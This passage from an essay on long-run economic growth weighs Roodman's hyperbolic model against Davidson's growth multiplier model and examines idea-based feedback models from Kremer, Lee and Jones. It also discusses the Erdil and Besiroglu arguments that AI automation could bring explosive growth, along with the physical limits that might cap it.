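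Davidson's explanation is that the slowdown since the mid-twentieth century has more influence on a shorter series. In Roodman's preferred sample, fewer than a quarter of the observations date from 1950 or later. If the sample started in 1600, eight of its 14 dates would be from 1950 or later. Davidson reports that fitting models of this type to data that start in 1950 usually gives a negative B, which means that growth slows as output rises.

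A simpler calculation shows how much B varies between periods. For each set of three dates, the table gives the B of the smooth growth curve that passes through Roodman's three output figures.

| Dates | B |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE, 1 CE, 1500 | 0.28 |
| 1 CE, 1500, 1820 | 1.14 |
| 1500, 1820, 1913 | 1.36 |
| 1820, 1913, 1960 | 0.42 |
| 1913, 1960, 2019 | 0.28 |
| 1960, 1990, 2019 | −0.12 |

None of these values is very close to 0.55. The estimate for the whole record blends different responses of growth to output. The response was weak before 1500, very strong from then until the First World War, and weak afterwards, and it has since disappeared.

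Some of this variation could be chance. Three figures determine the curve exactly, so any shock changes B. Unusually fast growth from 1820 to 1913, for example, raises B for 1500 to 1913 and lowers it for 1820 to 1960. But a single slow step in the growth rate, of the kind that Garfinkel favours, would produce the same sequence. The variation also helps to explain why people who study different periods disagree. Yakovenko's 2025 curve for population starts in about 1693 and approaches a B of 1, which is much closer to the values for the early modern period than to Roodman's estimate for the whole record.

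Economies at the frontier of technology stopped accelerating earlier. Davidson looked at graphs for the United States, England and France and judged by eye, without fitting a model, that growth clearly accelerates in series that start in 1700 or 1800 but looks exponential in series that start around 1900. His judgement agrees with the weak result for French income.

### Doubt about the equation itself

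The standard error of eight years on Roodman's date of 2047 applies only to the median. Individual futures in the model vary more, because shocks can bring growth forward or set it back. Davidson reports that the median year in which they first reach growth of 30% a year is 2043, and that 80% of them first reach that rate between 2034 and 2065. Even this range assumes that the equation is right.

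To test a different equation, Davidson built what he calls a growth multiplier model and fitted it to the same output series. Growth still tends to speed up as output rises, but the model changes how growth in one period affects growth in the next. Roodman's model starts the next year's forecast from the expected growth rate, even if growth has been well below expectations for decades. Davidson thought this unrealistic, since slow growth usually persists from one period to the next.

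His model works as follows:

1. Divide history into periods in each of which output rises by a factor of 1.6.
2. Calculate average growth in each period and divide it by average growth in the period before. A ratio of 1.5 means that growth became half as fast again.
3. Starting from the growth rate of the most recent period, draw one of these historical ratios at random and multiply the growth rate by it.
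4. Work out how long output takes to rise by another factor of 1.6 at the new rate, then repeat.

On average, growth became about 40% faster with each doubling of output. This corresponds to a B of 0.49 and an F of 4.2, which is well within the range of Roodman's estimates. But the median date for 30% growth moves from 2043 to 2082, and the 80% range runs from 2035 to 2870.

The change in starting point hardly affects B but accounts for around 30 of the 39 years of delay, since a smooth curve with a B of 0.49 that starts at 3.5% growth in 2020 reaches 30% in about 2072. The range is enormous at the far end because a few unlucky draws can hold growth down for a very long time.

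Davidson then allowed for the possibility that old data are less relevant to the future. In his preferred version, an observation loses 10% of its weight each time output halves going back in time, so a figure from 1940 counts 73% as much as one from 2000, and a figure from 3000 BCE counts 23%. This moves the median to 2093 and leaves a 15% chance that growth never reaches 30%, but there is still a 10% chance that it does by 2036.

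With steeper discounts, the old figures lose their weight and the remaining data do little to constrain the estimate. If the weight falls by 30% for each halving of output, the median comes 190 years later than with no discount. But if each period is a doubling of output instead of a 1.6-fold rise, the same discount delays the median by only 34 years. The length of the periods is arbitrary and should make no difference. Davidson considers discounts of 20% or more unreasonable because they make a forecast for the next century depend almost entirely on the last 50 years.

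Davidson trusts his own model more than Roodman's as a projection based only on past growth. But he thinks his model overcorrects, since growth should return at least partly to its longer trend after a slow period. He expects the best model of this kind to lie somewhere between the two. Neither model accounts for the demographic transition, which he counts as a separate reason to expect later dates.

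## When growth models imply explosion

A fitted value of B measures how strongly growth has risen with output but does not explain the rise. Economists usually explain it by a feedback loop in which more output supports more people, who produce more ideas, which raise output further. Growth models show when this feedback leads to an explosion, so they help in judging whether the acceleration could return.

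### Why ideas can make growth speed up

Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Any number of farmers can use the same method of rotating crops, whereas a tractor can plough only one field at a time. Davidson, following the economist Paul Romer, explains that doubling the number of factories and workers would double output, because the new factories could use the existing designs. If technology also doubled, so that every factory made twice as much from the same machines and workers, output would be four times as large. People, capital and technology together therefore have increasing returns.

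Increasing returns speed up growth when some output is invested in expanding every input. Suppose a society invests a fixed share of its output in each input, and doubling all the inputs quadruples output. Once the inputs have doubled, investment is four times as large but the inputs are only twice as large, so each input grows twice as fast as before. The growth rate has doubled while output has risen fourfold, so F is 4 and B is 0.5. Roodman's estimate of B from historical output is close, at 0.55. This is encouraging for the theory, but other assumptions about research give other values of B.

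An input is accumulable if it increases when output increases. Capital is accumulable in almost every growth model. Models of very long-run growth are distinctive in assuming that population is accumulable too.

### Kremer's population equation

Kremer's model needs only technology, people and land:

output = A × p^α × land^(1−α)

A is the level of technology, p is population and α is labour's share of output, about two-thirds. The amount of land is fixed, so a larger population lowers income per person unless technology improves. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income per person is above a certain level, shrinks when it is below, and adjusts at once. Income per person therefore stays at that level. If land is set to 1, income per person is A × p^(α−1), which can only stay constant if

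population growth = technology growth / (1 − α)

With α at two-thirds, population grows three times as fast as technology.

Kremer also assumes that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and if each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage,

technology growth = g × p

where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two equations gives

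population growth = (g / (1 − α)) × p

This is the growth equation with B = 1. Kremer's estimated slope, about half a percentage point of growth per billion people, would mean that a billion people improve technology by about 0.17% a year.

The most populous countries have often not been the most inventive, which is an objection to Kremer's model. Kremer replies that the equation applies to everyone who can learn from one another, not to single countries. Belgium, for example, is richer than Zaire because its skills and institutions let it use inventions from all over the world. He also allows research productivity to rise with income, which could explain why crowded, poor countries invent less. This does not change the model's prediction over time, because income per person stays constant in the Malthusian model while population grows.

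The assumption that each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage is more doubtful. The economist Charles Jones pointed out that it would have made technology grow ever faster after the Second World War, which did not happen. He proposed a more general rule:

yearly increase in technology = g × p × A^θ

Kremer's simple model has θ = 1. If θ is below 1, each percentage improvement in technology takes more research than the last. In the Malthusian world, population growth is then proportional to p^(1 − (1−α)(1−θ)). If each invention adds the same absolute amount to technology, θ is 0, B is two-thirds and F is 2.8. Acceleration is weaker than in the simple model, but it still leads to infinity. Growth can therefore keep accelerating even as ideas become harder to find, provided that more output still brings more people.

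Kremer also considers whether technology might have accelerated independently of population. To match the historical record, θ would have to be about 4. Since technology had doubled after the war, its growth rate would then have risen eightfold, but nothing like that happened.

### The same feedback without infinity

Ronald Lee's 1988 model, on which Kremer built, has almost the same economics. Roodman describes it as combining a fixed stock of natural resources with population and technology. Population grows faster when output per person is higher, and technology grows faster when population is larger. Technological progress also slows population growth directly, which lets the model account for falling fertility.

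Lee's model never reaches infinity, however, because its growth rates depend on logarithms, while Kremer's depend on powers. The feedback from people to ideas does not by itself imply a singularity, because the result also depends on how strongly the modeller assumes growth responds to size.

Kremer's choice has a clearer justification, since we would naturally expect twice as many inventors to make twice as many inventions. Lee relied on the economist Ester Boserup's argument that crowding forces people to adopt better methods. Kremer objects that if this were so, people should have invented less as they became richer, but income and invention rose together. His proportional rule is also a simplification, because some inventors duplicate each other's work and others benefit from having more colleagues.

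### Several inputs and the condition for instability

Roodman extends the feedback to an economy with technology (A), capital, population, human capital (people's skills) and natural resources. In his example, output is A multiplied by each of capital, population and human capital to the power 0.3, and by resources to the power 0.1. Resources are fixed. Every other input changes by the same kind of rule:

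yearly change = s × A^φ × output − depreciation

Each input has its own s and φ. For technology, φ measures the returns to research. If φ is zero, a given investment always adds the same amount to technology, and if φ is negative, the investment adds less as technology advances. Roodman sets φ to −0.1 for population and 0.1 for human capital, so that parents in a more advanced economy have fewer children and educate them more.

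This model has no general formula for when output takes off, so Roodman simulated it. He started population at 1 and the other inputs at 0.03117, and the economy barely changed for a very long time before exploding around 1800. When he started the other inputs at 0.03107, a third of a per cent lower, depreciation outran investment and the economy never escaped poverty.

Between these two paths there is a balance at which investment exactly replaces depreciation. Roodman asks whether an economy near that balance would return to it, and shows that it would not if

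sum of (exponent × φ) over all inputs + (1 − φ of technology) × (sum of exponents − 1) > 0

The condition is easier to read if technology affects only research, or if its effects on investment in the other inputs cancel out, as they do in the example. From here on, φ without qualification means the value for technology, and r means the combined exponent of all the other accumulable inputs. For φ below 1, the economy is then unstable if

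r + 1/(1 − φ) > 1

In Roodman's example r is 0.9, so the economy is unstable, and can collapse as well as explode, as long as φ is above −9. If resources could also be accumulated, r would be 1 and the economy would be unstable at any value of φ.

Steady growth is no easier to obtain. Capital grows at a constant rate only if output grows as fast as capital, and technology does so only if output grows 1 − φ times as fast as technology. When every input that affects growth can be accumulated, both conditions can hold only if r + 1/(1 − φ) is exactly 1. The model has no mechanism to keep it there, and growth accelerates if the value is slightly larger and dies away if it is slightly smaller.

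Robert Solow's standard model avoids this problem because labour and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Capital has diminishing returns, so it cannot accelerate on its own, and its growth settles at a rate determined by theirs. Roodman argues that such a model produces steady growth because the modeller assumes steady growth in labour and technology. It can describe the past century well, but it does not explain why growth has been steady.

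### What B implies about research

Roodman uses the larger model to interpret B. He assumes that all inputs are accumulable, that those other than technology have constant returns (r = 1), and that technology has no average effect on investment in them. Close to an explosion, he approximates the growth rate of each input as its own level raised to a common power, λ. Doubling every input quadruples output, so B, the power for output, is half of λ. In the model φ equals λ − 1/λ, which gives

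φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

For B = 0.552 this is 1.104 − 0.906, or about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18, so investment in research appears to have had roughly constant returns over the whole record.

Modern data suggest much lower returns. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied American research from 1930 to 2015 and obtained a figure equivalent to −2.1. They measured research effort by dividing spending by the wages of skilled workers. In Roodman's model, research uses output in general, so he divided by consumer prices instead and obtained −3. At that value, each time technology doubles, the same investment adds only an eighth as much to it as before.

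Putting φ = −3 into the approximation gives a B of 0.15 and an F of about 100. If all the inputs were accumulable and output were growing at 3%, output would become infinite in about 220 years. But the approximation is rather loose when φ is this far from zero. Roodman also gives an exact solution for the case without depreciation, in which B equals 1/(2 − φ) under the same assumptions.

| φ | B, approximation | F | Years to infinity from 3% growth | B, exact solution | F | Years to infinity from 3% growth |
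|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 3.5 | 60 | 0.56 | 3.5 | 60 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 4 | 67 | 0.50 | 4 | 67 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 9.4 | 108 | 0.33 | 8 | 100 |
| −3 | 0.15 | 97 | 220 | 0.20 | 32 | 167 |

Under either formula, worse returns to research delay the explosion but do not prevent it. Whether growth explodes depends on which inputs can be accumulated, and the estimate of B affects only how fast it does so.

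The gap between 0.2 and −3 could mean that ideas have become harder to find. Roodman accepts that this may be true of the last 50 years but sees no clear trend over the longer record. The gap could also arise if better institutions caused part of the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution, because a model without institutions would count their effect as an effect of research and overestimate φ.

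### When more output stops bringing more people

Suppose that population no longer responds to output and that capital, with an exponent of 0.3, is the only accumulable input besides technology. With φ at −3, r + 1/(1 − φ) is 0.3 + 0.25, well below 1. The explosion disappears, and growth comes to depend on population growth, n:

output growth = n × (1 − r) / (1 − r − 1/(1 − φ))

For these values, output grows at about 1.6 times n, the population growth rate. If population grows by 1% a year, output grows by 1.6% and income per person by 0.6%. If population stops growing, income per person eventually stops growing too. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research inside the model produces new technology, but sustained growth depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. The 0.6% is lower than the roughly 2% that leading economies have achieved. Rising education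 and a growing share of people in research can explain part of the difference, but neither can rise for ever.

Davidson considers this the best available account of modern growth and puts about 75% probability on the view that growing population ultimately explains it. Davidson looked for models in which research keeps growth exponential without a growing population, and found that nearly all of them require some parameter to have an exact value. A 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto does not have this requirement. In that model, faster growth attracts new firms, which spread research more thinly and hold the growth rate steady. But the model also implies that the number of firms must grow faster than population, and that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. Davidson finds both implausible.

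Falling returns to research could also have ended the acceleration, but Davidson concludes that the change in population mattered more. In the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating despite the observed returns if rising output had continued to increase the population. Once it no longer did, growth would have stopped accelerating even with considerably better returns.

That conclusion does not hold for every value of φ. With capital's exponent at 0.3, capital and technology can explode without any contribution from population if φ is above about −0.43. By Roodman's approximation, this corresponds to a B above 0.40, and all his estimates of B for GWP are higher. If his B of 0.55 measures research returns, population alone therefore cannot explain the twentieth century. Either the returns have fallen, or the historical estimate includes something other than research.

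Kremer shows how accelerating growth could have brought about the change. In the fuller version of his model, population takes time to respond to income. As technology grows faster, population has to grow faster to hold income down, and population grows faster only if income is somewhat higher. Eventually the required population growth exceeds the highest rate reached at any income. Income then rises freely, and population growth falls because richer people have fewer children.

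Later growth depends on θ and on how many children rich people have. If θ is 1, technology settles at a constant growth rate when population levels off, but income growth rises without limit when population keeps growing. If θ is below 1, income growth becomes proportional to population growth. The model can therefore describe thousands of years of acceleration and, with a plausible θ, predict no explosion afterwards.

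### Machines that can replace workers

Robots could also supply labour. Davidson imagines a company announcing robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. Total labour is then human labour plus robot labour. More ideas lead to more output, which can pay for more robots, which produce more ideas. Labour can again grow with output, even though families still have few children.

In the instability condition, r rises from about 0.3 to nearly 1. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives an equivalent condition and, using the estimate by Bloom and colleagues, finds that growth becomes hyperbolic if r is above 0.68. With Roodman's figure of −3, the threshold is 0.75. If machines fully replaced workers, r would exceed both thresholds, so the fact that ideas are getting harder to find does not refute the argument.

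Hyperbolic growth can start slowly, however. Starting from 3% growth, the exact solution with φ = −3 takes 167 years to reach infinity. The case for growth above 30% within decades relies on the growth rate jumping suddenly when machines become able to replace workers, because factories can produce machines much faster than families raise children.

Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate this with a model that has no technological progress at all. Output depends on capital and workers with constant returns, and society invests in both machines and AI workers. Growth is exponential, but the rate can be very high. It exceeds 30% a year if

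cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)

They use estimates of the brain's computing power and of hardware prices to put the cost of an AI that matches a worker at about $15,000. Growth of 30% then requires an ordinary savings rate of about 20%. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as they assume, the cost is $150,000 and society would have to save its entire output. Cheaper hardware or more efficient software would make 30% growth easier to reach, while the cost of robot bodies, which they leave out, would make it harder. In the model, cutting the cost tenfold makes growth five times as fast.

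Many economic models predict that machines able to replace all workers would speed up growth. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this agreement as strong evidence, but it is weaker than the number of models suggests. Most of the models get this result by assuming that investment can increase the supply of labour, so they would all fail if that assumption were false.

### The main objections

The most serious objection is that people may continue to do some essential tasks because machines cannot do them, the law forbids automating them, or customers prefer a person. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the tasks that people still do limit total output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could still rise if machines provided unlimited amounts of everything else. Let f be the share of tasks that only people do, and let ρ be a negative number that is further from zero when tasks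 are harder to substitute. Output then rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

With f at 10% and ρ at −1, output rises 100-fold, which would mean growth of at least 30% a year if spread evenly over 17 years or less. With f at 25% and ρ at −2, output rises only eightfold, so the change would have to take less than eight years to produce the same growth rate. In both cases the rise is a one-off. An essential task that never becomes automated keeps output finite in this model, but still allows several years of extraordinary growth.

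The calculation is also generous, because machines will not supply unlimited input to any task. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if machines add only nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation raises output at most tenfold. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

Automation might also be slow. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread over 80 years averages only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think such a delay unlikely, partly because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so most of the gain comes near the end even if automation proceeds at a constant pace. Regulation could also slow automation, but they doubt that governments could hold back something so valuable for decades. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers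 got around the ban until its repeal in the 1840s.

Sceptics also point out that electricity and computers did not make growth accelerate. Defenders of the argument reply that neither turned labour as a whole into something investment could increase. The distinction is fair, but it means the past century offers no direct test of the argument. Davidson notes that the economist William Nordhaus looked in economic data for early signs of an explosion and did not find them. In 2021 Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that an explosion would occur within about 20 years, but not as evidence about later decades.

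Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%. This estimate combines a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time with a chance of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the second probability at about 50%. They judge each of nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to block explosive growth, but their 50% estimate allows for the possibility that one of them succeeds.

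### What keeps output finite

Delays are enough to keep output finite, as Roodman noted. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, reach a similar conclusion from a theory in which new things arise as combinations of existing ones. Their curves have singularities when time is continuous but not when the process advances in separate steps.

In continuous time, an economy with B = 1 and initial growth of 3% a year reaches infinite output after 33 years. If it instead grows once a year, at a rate proportional to its size at the start of the year, output rises about 12-fold by year 33 and about a million-fold by year 40. Yearly steps remove the infinity, but explosive growth still arrives at about the same time. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly find that delays of a few years in turning investment into new AI workers reduce growth only slightly in their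 model.

Physical limits are more restrictive. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up. If energy use rose in proportion to output, output could grow by 30% a year for 26 years before it required all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

How much these limits matter depends on B. Starting from 3% growth with a B of 0.55, a thousandfold rise in output raises growth to about 130% a year, so the energy limit would cut off only the final stage of the explosion. With a B of 0.2, the exact value for φ = −3, the same rise in output raises growth to only 12%. Energy would then run short before growth reached 30%, unless automation had already raised the growth rate or output needed much less energy by then.

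A fixed resource does not prevent the explosion in Roodman's model, because the resource's exponent is only 0.1 and the other inputs make up for it. His simulation collapses only because production also depletes the resource. Even so, the resource's slow renewal, at 0.1% a year, brings the take-off forward by about 1,000 years before the collapse happens.
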